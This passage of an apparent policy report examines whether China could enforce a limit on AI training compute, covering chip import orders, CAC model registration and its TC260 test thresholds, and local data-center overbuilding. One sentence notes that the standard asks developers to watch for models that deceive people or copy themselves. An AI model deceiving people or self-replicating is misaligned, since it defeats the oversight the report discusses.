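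China's order to use only domestic AI chips applies to data centers that have received "any state funds." Most Chinese data centers have received some, according to investingLive's *China stipulates that state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips* (2025), so the order covers many that the state does not own. The state could impose an AI limit on private centers in the same way, as a condition of past or future subsidies.

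It is harder to know how well the order worked. Removing installed chips is costly, so a local official whose campus is 28% complete has a reason to report 31%. Without a published text or a list of the affected projects, outsiders cannot easily count how many sites complied.

The H200 is a better test because companies wanted it badly. The United States agreed to sell it to approved Chinese customers in December 2025, but Chinese customs at first kept it out, and officials advised companies to buy foreign chips only when necessary. Beijing approved the first purchases in late January. Tang and Tran write that it also reportedly tied some approvals to buying domestic chips under a 70:30 ratio.

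By May, Washington had cleared ten Chinese firms to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but the firms pulled back after guidance from Beijing and no chips had arrived, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, on 21 August, almost seven months after the first approvals. Some of China's most powerful private companies had gone without chips they had tried to order in huge numbers, which is strong evidence that Beijing can quickly make them obey an instruction that goes against their commercial interests.

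This episode is weaker evidence that Beijing could enforce an AI limit. The US was partly responsible for the delay, since the guidance in May responded to unspecified changes on its side. An import ban is also easy to police, because the chips have to pass through customs and Nvidia is unlikely to ship them to a customer that lacks permission, whereas a ban on a type of training has no equivalent checkpoint. The companies could also rent foreign chips abroad instead.

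Beijing relaxed its position when the shortage of compute worsened. In July, analysts said it would allow limited purchases to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" (Feng 2026, *Game-changer?*). By late September, officials had signaled that some firms might also be allowed to buy a new Nvidia chip for professional workstations (Liu, *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba*). Beijing broke no promise by changing its own rules, but the change shows that the needs of AI companies influence the officials who would have to enforce a limit against them.

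Foreigners know about most of these orders only through leaks, and even people close to the subject can disagree about whether an order exists. In July Reuters and the Financial Times reported that officials were considering tighter export controls on advanced AI models, after meeting technology companies about restricting foreign access to them. The heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that the government had not pressed them to stop releasing their models openly. Graylin suggests that the laboratories may not have heard yet, that officials may have disagreed, or that the planned restriction may have been narrower. If Beijing enforced an AI limit by private instruction, foreign governments would have similar trouble telling whether it had given the instruction.

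### Party cells and summonses

The Party also operates inside companies through Party cells, which Chinese law requires firms to set up. By 2023 private companies had 1.6 million cells, according to official figures that von Carnap cites. Experts he cites think coverage in the technology industry is close to 100%. Alibaba had 200 cells with more than 7,000 Party members as early as 2018. The cells teach ideology, check that the company follows regulations, and monitor loyalty to the Party. Sometimes they influence executives' decisions.

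Seven thousand members would be a lot of potential informants about a secret training run, but their pay and prospects depend on the company, and most of them would have no access to its computing records. Nothing in von Carnap's account suggests that cells have reported on chips or training, so their value for enforcing an AI limit is a guess.

Regulators can also summon company managers for formal interviews. They held 1,998 in the first 500 days after the Cybersecurity Law took effect in 2017, about four a day, and 11,159 in 2024, about thirty a day. These totals cover many companies and kinds of offense. Officials use the power routinely, but the rising total could also mean that firms keep breaking the rules.

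Chinese officials can put heavy pressure on individual executives. In 2018 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, published a self-criticism in which he admitted failures in content moderation and pledged loyalty to socialist values. Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticized regulators in a 2020 speech and then disappeared from public view for three months. Private shareholders held nearly all the equity in both companies. An executive who remembers Ma's case would think hard before defying an AI order that Beijing clearly cared about.

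### Whether the small stakes add anything

Owning 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary seems to add little to the state's power over the company if officials can already stop it from importing chips and make its founder disappear from public life. The state's stakes in ByteDance and Alibaba played no visible part in the chip orders, which went to firms with and without state shareholders.

The argument for state shareholdings is that an order works only if officials can tell when someone disobeys it. A director who reads investment plans every quarter might notice a project that the company had not reported, but how likely this is depends on where the ceiling on computing is set. If an hour on an H100 costs $2 and the chips average a third of their rated speed, a run of 10^27 operations would take about 830 million chip-hours and cost roughly $1.7 billion, which would be hard to leave out of a company's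 investment plans. A run of 10^24 operations would cost about $1.7 million, and the board of a company like ByteDance would probably not hear of it.

Even under a high ceiling, the directors appointed so far are poorly placed to spot breaches. Wu's background is in propaganda, and he sits on the board of a unit that holds app licenses. The state fund's stake in DeepSeek is more useful because it is in the developer itself and carries votes. Beijing could also order companies to report their large training runs. The fund's access would then help officials check the reports, which is probably the best argument for keeping a stake too small to win a vote.

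State shareholders would also make it harder for Beijing to claim that a firm had acted alone. If inspectors caught DeepSeek breaking a limit, other governments would point out that a state fund had voting rights in the company and that two state telecom operators had invested in it.

### What these channels miss

A company can build a serious AI business without state shareholders. Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer, was DeepSeek's only funder for years, until DeepSeek took outside money in June 2026. Before then, regulators could still summon Liang, but the state had no investor in the company to report what he was building. A smaller, less known owner with a few hundred chips and no subsidies could escape the attention DeepSeek attracted, and would probably fall below the threshold for a separate energy review.

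Smuggled chips bypass the import approvals. Tang and Tran describe recent cases in which Chinese firms appear to have used intermediaries to get advanced chips, and note that shell companies can hide the real buyer. The owner of smuggled chips may have to hide them from Beijing as well as Washington, which makes them less likely to appear in any official record. Beijing's limits on legal imports may increase smuggling, since a company that cannot get a license has more reason to buy smuggled chips.

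Computing rented abroad may be a bigger gap than either, because the best Chinese developers already depend on it. People at the World AI Conference told Graylin that frontier training still relied largely on offshore partners' Nvidia Blackwell chips, which are newer than the H200. Some of this is official policy. ByteDance and Tencent each have an American-licensed allowance of up to 100,000 H200s, and James reports that most of those chips must stay outside the mainland. China's energy officials, grid companies and network monitors cannot monitor a data center in another country, and the government there may know only the name of the customer or an intermediary. The cloud provider meters the work and could cut it off, but a developer can split a run among several providers so that each sees only a small part. Tang and Tran's working group suggested that if a run could be split across ten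 clusters, overseers would need to set their reporting threshold about ten times lower. Beijing still has power over the parent company, whose founders, engineers and bank accounts are mostly in China. If Beijing knew about a run in Malaysia, it could order the company to stop it as easily as one in Inner Mongolia.

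## Algorithm filing and model registration

Officials can stop a forbidden training run only if they know about it. The CAC, China's internet regulator, already makes AI companies report through two procedures. Algorithm filing began in 2022 and covers software that ranks, recommends or generates content online. Model registration began in 2023 and covers chatbots and other generative AI services. The two procedures require different submissions at different times, and only model registration can delay a launch, though English-language accounts often call both "the algorithm registry".

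### Algorithm filing

China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. They cover algorithms that generate content, personalize feeds, rank items, filter search results or make dispatching decisions, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a guide by lawyers at Han Kun. A company must file if its service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", meaning it could shape what many people think or bring them together to act. Since January 2023, the duty has also applied to deep synthesis, the official term for machine-made text, voices and images, and to firms that supply the technology for someone else's service.

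A company has ten working days after launch to submit the type of algorithm, its field of use, a security self-assessment, and a text for publication. Officials then have thirty working days to check the file and issue a number. The public entry briefly explains how the algorithm works and what it is for. According to The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules*, companies must keep officials informed as the software changes, and officials most closely watch the apps they think influence public opinion most.

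Algorithm filing and model registration requirements do not depend on the amount of compute used. A delivery company may have to file the algorithm that assigns orders to couriers, even though training it might take only a few servers, while a company that trains a very large model only for its own researchers does not have to file anything.

### Model registration

The Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. Under Article 17, a service that could influence public opinion, such as a chatbot, must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm before it opens to the public. The company applies to the cyberspace office in its province, which reviews the file and tests the model. The CAC in Beijing then makes the decision.

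In February 2024, TC260, a standards committee associated with the CAC, set out what the assessment should contain. The committee requires companies to test at least the following:

| Test | Smallest sample checked by hand | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions covering 31 risks | 1,000 questions, from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
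| Harmless questions on sensitive subjects | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused |
| Training data | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |

A model can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. That failure rate may be tolerable for political content, where one bad answer reaches one user, but a single accurate answer about making a pathogen could lead to disaster. The document that sets this threshold also tells developers to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it sets no test for any of these.

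An app that only calls a registered model needs a simpler registration with the local cyberspace office. By 31 October 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had cleared 1,245 services and local offices had registered 955 such apps, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The CAC cleared 64 services in 2023 and 238 in 2024 (Singer and Sheehan, *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads*, 2025), 446 in 2025 (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026), and 497 in the first ten months of 2026.

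These totals count registered services, not models or companies, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out. One company can register several services, and one model can run many of them. The city of Beijing had about 30% of the registered models in January 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026), so its cyberspace office probably has far more experience with these reviews than most provincial offices do.

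### What officials learn about training

The Measures let officials ask a provider about the source, size and type of its training data and about how its algorithm works. The Measures do not mention the amount of compute, the chips or the location of the cluster. The application form, which companies get from the provincial office, reportedly has a heading for the computing resources used in training. Even if it does, companies report this information themselves, after the training run has finished. The published list gives only details such as the service's name, its provider and its province.

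Officials could estimate the compute from things they are already entitled to ask. For the main stage of training, researchers use the approximation

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of the model's internal values (parameters) that it uses for each piece of text, and D is the number of pieces of text, or tokens, it trains on. A model that used 100 billion parameters per token and trained on 20 trillion tokens would have needed about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. That is twelve times the strictest proposed ceiling, 10^24, and about a hundredth of the loosest, 10^27. The estimate leaves out failed runs and later stages of training, and a company with something to hide could understate its data. But it would let officials notice a registered model that was far too large for the chips its developer had declared.

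Registration comes long after training. Baidu was running an invitation-only version of its Ernie Bot chatbot in March 2023, and it opened the service to the public on 31 August, 16 days after the Measures took effect. It had therefore trained a version of the model at least five months before it could launch publicly. If that training run had broken an AI limit, the CAC could not have prevented the breach by refusing registration.

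The Measures exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer could therefore train a model far above an agreed ceiling, use it internally to write code and design its successor, and sell access abroad without having to register the model with the CAC.

Open-weight models are probably outside the rules as well, at least when the developer only posts the weights (the trained internal values) for others to download. Hogue-Spears stresses in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built* that the Measures regulate the service rather than the model. Whoever builds a public chatbot in China on those weights has to register it. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, then the largest open model in the world at 2.8 trillion parameters, according to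 the law firm Merits & Tree's newsletter, *人工智能月刊* (2026). If the CAC had objected to such a model after its release, it could have kept the model out of Chinese apps, but nobody could have recalled the copies already downloaded.

Officials check services after registering them. Singer and Sheehan report that specialized CAC teams audited companies, mainly to see how their models answered politically sensitive questions. Apps must also display the name and number of the registered model they use, which lets an inspector trace an app to a developer. Updates seem to get less attention. In September and October 2026, when more than 1,100 services were on its list, the CAC recorded a change of details for only one. Developers revise their models much more often than that, so either most revisions do not need reporting or companies do not report them.

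### Refusals, removals and delays

The CAC announces the services it clears but not how many applications it has refused, sent back or left waiting. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate a pass rate, which would be the best single measure of how strict the review is.

Apple launched its Apple Intelligence features in the United States in October 2024. The CAC announced their registration in China on 15 July 2026, more than twenty months later, along with six other services that run on phones, including those of Huawei, Xiaomi and Samsung. Apple waited for clearance despite the size of the Chinese market, which is good evidence that large firms do not simply ignore the requirement. The case is weaker evidence of how long a review takes, because Apple needed Chinese partners, trade disputes with Washington may have played a part, and the CAC was handling a new category of service.

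Most penalties concern content or failure to register, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a legal review of 2025. In June 2025, Shanghai's cyberspace office summoned the company behind 筑梦岛, a companion chatbot, over vulgar conversations. By that month, 15 large platforms under the office's supervision had removed more than 820,000 pieces of illegal content and 2,700 AI agents.

The CAC then ran a larger national campaign, with failure to register AI models among its main targets. Between April and early July 2026, officials dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps and agents and removed nine open-source datasets, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】內地整治AI應用亂象行動首階段處置逾1.4萬款違規AI產品*. At the end of August, the two official lists together held 1,843 services and apps, based on the totals in Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The 14,000 include products with other offenses, such as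 unlabeled AI content, so outsiders cannot tell how many were unregistered. Still, the gap between the two figures suggests that many small operators had skipped registration.

Officials found these products partly because the public uses them. They could search app stores, take complaints from users and enlist platforms' help. Huawei's app store, for example, has added a registration check. A secret training run has no public users, so the campaign is poor evidence that officials would find one.

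### The Cybersecurity Law and later rules

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, includes a new article on AI. Under it, the state supports research, expands computing infrastructure, and strengthens risk monitoring and security supervision. The article could support later rules on AI risks, but it does not give any official the power to cap the compute used in a training run.

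The amendments also raised penalties, according to Wang's *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (2026). The maximum fine for the most serious violations is now 10 million yuan, or about $1.4 million. The increase matters because the generative AI Measures set no fines of their own and rely on other laws. Still, a training run of 10^27 operations would cost roughly $1.7 billion, so even the maximum fine would add less than 0.1 percent to that cost. A company would worry far more about an order to suspend its services.

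*Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) reports that the law now also reaches further abroad. The extension targets foreign actors who threaten Chinese networks, and it would probably not help with a Chinese company's training run in a Malaysian data center.

Most of the newer rules concern finished products. Companies have had to label AI-generated content since September 2025 and keep companion chatbots from encouraging emotional dependence since July 2026. etnet's *【ＡＩ】國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展* describes a draft from the National Data Administration that would require AI companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful output. Companies that do might face less liability.

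The draft ethics review rules that MIIT and other bodies published in August 2025 come closest to regulating development itself. Certain research and development projects would need a second review by outside experts after passing an initial one. The list covers systems that merge humans with machines, steer public opinion or make highly autonomous decisions. Officials can change the list, so they could add very large training runs without creating a new procedure. But the experts would judge a project's ethics from its paperwork, and the draft doesn't provide a way for them to learn how many chips the project had used.

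A general AI Law could go further. On 31 July 2026, the NDRC's spokesman said the government would speed up work on it, according to 钛媒体's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026). Some of the academic debate is moving the other way. In October, Zhejiang University scholars published a proposed text that responds to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work and too many procedures before launch, according to Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026). Companies that already object to registering a chatbot would presumably object more strongly to applying for permission to train one.

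### Whether the system could take on an AI limit

Through registration, officials decide whether the public may use a finished model. Most AI limits would require officials to approve training runs before they begin.

Hogue-Spears, an independent researcher, thinks Beijing could easily extend its pre-release review to cover dangerous capabilities. Officials already decide what evidence a company must submit, and the company cannot release its product until they are satisfied. In his view, testing for dangerous capabilities would need new standards but no new legal theory. He suggests that companies could disclose advanced cyber and autonomous capabilities, report again after retraining a model or connecting it to new tools, and accept conditions on who may use it.

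The way the system has grown gives some support for this. Singer and Sheehan note that the CAC built model registration on its experience with algorithm filing, which taught its staff what information was useful and what companies could realistically do. The CAC has since added companion chatbots and models that run on phones. The workload would not be an obstacle under a high ceiling, because the CAC cleared 133 services in September and October, more than three per working day, and China has only about 52 sites with more than 10,000 AI chips.

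But every addition that Hogue-Spears proposes would take effect when a model is released or changed. Suppose a company expects to gain 10 from a forbidden model, 6 from selling it to the Chinese public and 4 from using it internally and selling it abroad. A release gate that never failed would eliminate the gain from public sales in China, but the company would still train the model if training cost less than 4.

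Singer and Sheehan's history gives a further reason for caution. The CAC designed its registers to protect the Party's control of information, and its auditors have focused on political answers. Reading a cluster's logs takes a different skill, and MIIT's energy inspectors, who already ask data-center owners which chips they use and whether they train models, would be better prepared to do it.

The CAC also tried to regulate training directly but retreated. Its first draft of the Measures, in April 2023, would have required all training data to be true, accurate, objective and diverse, and to reflect socialist values. Developers could not have met that standard with ordinary internet data. Scholars published objections, Baidu and others lobbied, and by July the regulators had settled for requirements that mostly concern what the public sees. This fits the view that Chinese policy is made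 through bargaining, in which affected companies can reshape even a rule the Party cares about.

This one retreat is better evidence that Beijing will not burden its developers when it thinks they are losing than that it cannot regulate training. In 2023, Chinese developers were well behind OpenAI and the economy was weak. Singer and Sheehan find that Beijing tends to loosen control in such periods and tighten it when it feels strong. A ceiling on the largest training runs would also affect a few companies, while the draft rule would have affected all of them.

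### What an amendment would have to change

A minimal clause requiring approval for training might read: "No organization may begin training a model expected to use more than 10^27 operations, in China or through an affiliate or provider abroad, without prior approval." It would replace the present trigger, a service that could influence public opinion, with a compute threshold. It would also have to override the exemption for research and internal use, or a developer could avoid needing approval by promising not to release the model.

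The application would have to state the planned number of operations, the number and type of chips, every site involved and the dates. The developer would report again when the run ended, and officials would compare its figures with the load data and electricity records that other agencies already collect. Officials would also need authority to halt a run in progress and to impose penalties in proportion to its cost.

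App stores offer a useful example for enforcement. Cloud companies and data-center operators could refuse to start a large computing job unless the customer supplied an approval number, just as Huawei's app store checks for registration. This would not stop a company that trained on its own cluster.

The CAC probably could not require permits for training on its own. Under China's Administrative Licensing Law, a ministry's own rules cannot establish a new license, which is one reason the CAC's procedures are called filings. A formal permit to train would need a law, a State Council regulation or a State Council decision, and the planned AI Law would be the obvious place for it. Beijing could instead instruct the main developers privately, as it did with foreign chips. That would be faster, but foreign governments would have no text to read.

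## Data and field reports on local overbuilding

Since early 2025 Beijing has repeatedly told local governments not to build computing centers that lack customers. Many kept building, and much of what they built is underused. This is the closest thing to a test of whether local governments obey Beijing on AI compute, but it is imperfect because Beijing never asked them to stop building altogether.

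### Why cities build

China's boom in AI computing centers began after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. At its height, from late 2023 to early 2024, developers announced more than 500 data-center projects, according to Sixth Tone, a Shanghai-based magazine. *China's AI data center boom goes bust*, from Tom's Hardware, explains that the property slump had left officials looking for another source of growth, and AI seemed to offer one. Wu Hequan, of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, claimed that every yuan invested in computing adds three to four yuan to GDP, according to People's Daily Online's *China builds platform to hone AI edge* (2025). Even if he is wrong, officials can count construction spending toward their growth targets long before anyone knows whether the servers will have customers.

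The local benefits are visible in Ulanqab, a hub city in Inner Mongolia once known for potatoes. Global Times' *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub* cites an official who told Xinhua that one development zone there had 22 computing projects under construction and nearly 30,000 construction workers. CNA's *China's 'potato capital' cultivates new crop of data centres* reports that a farmer on the city's edge received more than 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) for 0.7 hectares of his land.

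Cities also use subsidized computing power to lure companies from one another. *Outlook*'s *警惕算力招商内卷* (2026), an investigation by Xinhua's weekly magazine, found one southern city offering up to 10 million yuan a year in vouchers to a company that rents compute for training, and a northeastern provincial capital offering up to 1 million. Some large cities in the Yangtze River Delta cover up to half the bill. A Jiangsu software firm told the magazine it had set up a joint venture in Shanghai because of such policies. A city that stopped paying would risk losing companies to its neighbors, so a general appeal for restraint gives each city little reason to stop first.

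Guo (2026), a Shanghai economist, writes in the opinion article *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”* that many local governments build computing centers and then wait for tenants, as they once did with property. Investors have often assumed that the government and state firms would become the customers. According to etnet's summary of a November 2026 piece in *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Central Party School, many localities also wanted an "entry ticket" to the industry in its early years, so they secured land and bought chips before finding out what users needed.

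### How many centers, and how idle

China had nearly 150 AI computing centers in operation by late 2024 and nearly 400 more under construction or planned. *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake*, by Irene and Nick for the newsletter ChinaTalk, cites these figures from the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily. Guo puts the number completed by the end of June 2026 at more than 500. If the two counts use the same definition, localities finished most of the projects that critics were already calling excessive. The definitions may differ, though, since Huxiu's *中国智算中心GPU利用率不足30%* (2026) counts only about 300 AI center projects. The industry ministry had licensed at least 7,000 computing centers of all kinds by mid-2025.

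That last number comes from a Reuters investigation of government procurement documents, carried by Malay Mail (2025). State spending on data centers recorded in these documents rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024. Localities cancelled 11 projects in 2023 and more than 100 in the following 18 months, which Reuters took as a sign of growing worry about returns.

The monthly rate of cancellations rose about sixfold while spending rose tenfold, so the share of projects that failed may not have risen at all. The documents cover only purchases made through government procurement, which would leave out most of what Alibaba or ByteDance builds for itself.

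Four of Reuters' sources put utilization at 20% to 30%. Similar figures appear throughout the Chinese press, but they don't all measure the same thing. *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026), from the Shanghai news site Guancha, distinguishes five meanings of "utilization".

| Meaning of "utilization" | What it counts | National figure |
|---|---|---|
| Rack occupancy | Racks with equipment in them | 71.4% at the end of June 2026 (*Study Times*) |
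| Running time | Whether installed machines stay in operation | 36.8% of chip-hours in 2025 (a ministry think tank) is the nearest |
| GPU utilization | How hard the chips work | 30% or less (Tencent Cloud, Inspur) |
| Effective training use | Useful work left after communication delays and faults | None published |
| Commercial use | Paid orders | None published |

Official statements tend to cite rack occupancy, which gives the highest number because a rack counts as occupied even if its server is idle. Rack occupancy figures also mix ordinary data centers with AI centers. Guancha finds the same fault in a widely shared estimate, from a JPMorgan report, that up to 80% of Chinese data centers may be idle. The Star's *Tech war* (2024) gave an even lower utilization figure, under 5%, but it described ordinary processors in privately held servers.

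People also misread the 30% figure for AI chips. Zhang Jin, a manager at Tencent Cloud, explained how he arrived at it, and Huxiu reproduces his formula:

useful output = rated capacity × efficiency × load.

Zhang puts average efficiency (how fast the chips run compared with their specification) at 0.6 and average load (the share of time they have work) at 0.5, which multiply to 0.3. By these estimates, the chips are idle about half the time, and the rest of the shortfall comes from chips running below their rated speed. Even a fully booked center would reach only 60% on this measure. Huxiu describes the whole 70% shortfall as idle capacity.

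The 36.8% utilization rate comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the think tank under the industry ministry. It estimated that customers used 1.4 billion of the 3.8 billion chip-hours that AI centers offered in 2025. The hours offered equal about 434,000 chips running all year. Official national capacity was around 750 EFLOPS by March 2025 and grew from there, so those chips would have had to average at least 1.7 times the H100's rated speed to account for all of it, and most chips in China are slower. The academy probably left out a large part of the national total, perhaps the clusters that internet companies build for their own use, which are the busiest.

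The sources are also less independent than their number suggests. Two of them, Tencent Cloud and the server maker Inspur, sell products that promise better use of chips. Huxiu, Guancha and the ChinaTalk article all describe the same center in an unnamed western city, where the racks were less than half full and the installed servers were under 30% used, and all three apparently draw on the same newspaper story. Many local centers are clearly underused, but nobody has published a reliable national utilization rate.

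### Warnings from Beijing and what followed

The NDRC began a nationwide assessment of data centers in early 2025. Reuters reported that the NDRC tightened scrutiny of projects planned after 20 March and banned local governments from taking part in small computing projects. Developers also had to show a purchase agreement for the computing power and meet a minimum utilization rate, according to a person familiar with the matter.

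In July 2025, Xi Jinping rebuked provinces for all crowding into the same industries, including AI and computing power. Business Standard's *Xi Jinping urges 'orderly exit' of outdated production capacity* (2025) describes a September article in which he called for tighter rules on what local governments may do to attract investment. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang asked for "orderly development" of computing while touring data centers in May 2026. *算力供给：短缺与闲置并存* (2026), published that June in *Banyuetan*, another Xinhua-run magazine, attributes the simultaneous shortage and idle capacity to a structural mismatch. In July the NDRC told developers to match projects to demand, and Huxiu reported that the agency had tightened restrictions on where large new centers could be built.

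The table shows these warnings alongside the growth of AI compute, calculated from official totals. The first three rows are approximate because the totals for March and September 2025 are derived from growth rates that officials announced a year later. The March rate comes from Huang (2026), *《駐京專電》發改委：截至3月底我國智能算力規模188萬P，為去年兩倍*.

| Quarter | Main signals from Beijing | AI compute added (EFLOPS) | Growth in the quarter |
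|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | NDRC assessment under way | 35 | 5% |
| July–September 2025 | Xi's rebuke and his September article | 266 | 34% |
| October–December 2025 | No major warning | 536 | 51% |
| January–March 2026 | Five-Year Plan asks for orderly construction | 292 | 18% |
| April–June 2026 | Ding's tour | 303 | 16% |
| July–September 2026 | NDRC and State Council on matching supply to demand | 407 | 19% |

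National capacity kept rising after every warning. The growth rate was lower in 2026 than in late 2025, but it then held steady at 16% to 19% a quarter, and the amount added rose from one quarter to the next. Capacity barely grew in the spring of 2025, but that was too soon after the NDRC acted for its action to be the cause. The jump that followed may partly reflect late reporting.

The table cannot show whether anyone changed their plans after Xi's rebuke, because capacity that opened in late 2025 mostly reflects earlier decisions. Guo estimates that a computing center usually takes two to three years to build, and the fastest on record took nine months. Spending and signed projects change sooner. Reuters counted 12.4 billion yuan of state procurement in roughly the first seven months of 2025, a yearly pace of about 21 billion, slightly below the year before. Most of it was in Xinjiang,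 which is not one of the eight national hubs.

Building also appears to have continued in places the warnings might have been expected to reach. In June 2026 Jiujiang, a city in Jiangxi province outside the hubs, was still subsidizing both computing and the electricity it uses, according to 张 and 徐 (2026). It had also invested more than half of a 2 billion yuan fund, mainly in power and computing infrastructure. In August 热米娜 (2026) described new clusters being built across Xinjiang with the regional government's support. Ulanqab had attracted 89 data-center projects by the end of June and had signed 109 by October, though the two counts may be based on different definitions of a project.

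Xi visited Ulanqab on 16 October and, according to Ginger River Review's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power*, warned against disorderly expansion and "involution-style" competition, the Chinese term for rivalry that exhausts competitors without benefiting any of them. When CNA's reporters went there in November, construction was continuing, and a food seller at one site expected two or three more years of business. Continued construction was to be expected only a month after the visit, and Xi had not told the city to stop.

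The ban on small projects with local government involvement would be a better test than the general warnings, because outsiders could in principle count violations. No official count has appeared. The procurement records that Reuters used would be the obvious place to look for violations, since a county that bought a few hundred AI chips after March 2025 would probably have had to publish a tender.

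### Whether computing moved west

The western program is a second test of central control, because the central government said where it wanted computing centers as well as how many. Irene and Nick argue that the program largely failed, citing a 2025 ranking of provinces by computing capacity from the ministry's think tank. The top ten, in order, are Hebei, Guangdong, Jiangsu, Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Shanghai, Zhejiang, Beijing, Shanxi and Shandong. Only Guizhou and Inner Mongolia belong to the remote west. They think developers mostly moved to cheaper land an hour or so outside the rich eastern cities, as they would have done anyway.

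They attribute this to planners misjudging the economics. The NDRC justified the program by claiming that electricity makes up 70% of a data center's operating costs. But chips and construction make up most of the full cost of an AI center, and a ChinaTalk colleague estimates that electricity is only about 5% of the three-year total for a 400 MW site. If so, halving the price of power would cut that total by about 2.5%. Centers in western China are also far from users and skilled staff. Officials say every province is within 20 milliseconds of the hubs, but Guo cites delays of up to 100 milliseconds between some regions and Shanghai.

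BloombergNEF's 2026 data, in which more than half of China's data-center projects are in the north and northwest, are more compatible with this claim than they seem. Hebei, which surrounds Beijing and heads the ChinaTalk list, counts as northern on one map and eastern on the other. A list of projects also includes unfinished centers, whereas a ranking published in 2025 covers centers that were running before the surge in Inner Mongolia.

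Irene and Nick report that 80% of China's computing was in the east in 2022. Guo cites official data showing that the east had 55.9% of AI compute and the west 32.6% at the end of June 2026. The 2022 figure probably includes ordinary computing, so the east's share may have fallen by less than the 24 points these figures suggest.

Electricity figures are harder to distort than computing capacity figures, which depend on how chips are counted. Computing centers in the Inner Mongolia hub increased their electricity consumption by 66.5% a year over the three years to 2025, compared with 33.3% in the hub around Beijing, according to National Energy Administration figures in UDN's *大陸算力網絡 平均增速39%*. At those rates, consumption grew about 4.6 times in Inner Mongolia and 2.4 times around Beijing, so Inner Mongolia's consumption nearly doubled relative to the Beijing hub's. The capacity figures are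 weaker evidence that Inner Mongolia grew unusually fast. Its computing capacity almost quadrupled in under two years, but the national AI total nearly tripled in the fifteen months to June 2026, so the region may have done little more than keep pace.

Much of the west's gain went to Inner Mongolia. In May 2026 the region had about a seventh of the country's AI compute, according to Global Times' *Inner Mongolia accelerates computing power network construction to boost AI, digital economy*. Ulanqab, a city there, is a four-hour drive from Beijing, with a network delay of under five milliseconds, so its growth partly fits the ChinaTalk account of building on the outskirts of big markets.

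It is harder to settle how much credit the program deserves. Computing centers in Inner Mongolia pay about 0.33 yuan per kilowatt-hour, less than half the price around Beijing and Shanghai, but the ChinaTalk estimate suggests that this saving matters little to owners of expensive chips. A power supply large enough for a gigawatt campus probably matters more, and eastern provinces with tight energy quotas cannot easily offer one. If that drew DeepSeek and Alibaba, Beijing's energy limits in the east may have moved more computing than its encouragement to build in the west.

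Supply in western China also seems to exceed local demand. Guo cites a market estimate that the west accounts for only 11% of demand, a third of its share of capacity. Training can run far from the customer, so some eastern customers can use western machines, but a town that built for local users would struggle to find enough of them. Beijing now criticizes the waste, though its own program may have added to it.

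### Disobedience, or a warning only against waste

One reading of this evidence is that local governments ignore Beijing. Beijing has complained about overbuilding for almost two years, yet utilization estimates have stayed around 30% and cities still compete with subsidies. The theory of fragmented authoritarianism predicts this behavior. Guo, who works at an official research institute, writes that local governments have not paid enough attention to changes in the market.

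The other reading is that Beijing wants much more computing and objects only to centers that stand empty. At Ulanqab, Xi also said the industry had broad prospects and told officials to finish the remaining projects on schedule, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *习近平考察中国AI算力重镇乌兰察布* (2026). Ding paired "orderly development" with a call to speed up the national network, according to People's Daily Online's *Chinese vice premier calls for accelerating national integrated computing network* (2026). Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang tours data centers to push compute buildout* (2026) interpreted the tour as a push for more building. In July the State Council asked for faster work on six infrastructure networks, including computing, while balancing construction with use, People's Daily (2026) reported. At the July briefing, the NDRC told developers to match demand but also cited estimates of 4 trillion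 yuan in new investment by 2030, according to The Korea Times' *Why Xi's warning against a 'blind' tech rush is suddenly ringing louder* (2026). That averages 800 billion yuan a year.

The second reading explains the national totals better. A government that wanted less computing would not plan to spend 4 trillion yuan on it, and a city that builds a busy center is doing what Beijing asked. But this doesn't show that localities fully complied. Beijing also wanted them to stop buying chips before finding customers, and there is little evidence that they stopped. The unchanged 30% average utilization doesn't show whether they did, because old centers would keep the average low even if every new one were full.

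Local officials could also evade the warnings without openly defying them. "Avoid blind competition" set no numerical limit, so any mayor could claim that it applied to other cities. The order to stop buying Nvidia chips, by contrast, specified a product and a group of buyers. An AI limit with a fixed ceiling would be closer to the chip order if Beijing gave it to local officials as a number and punished those who exceeded it.

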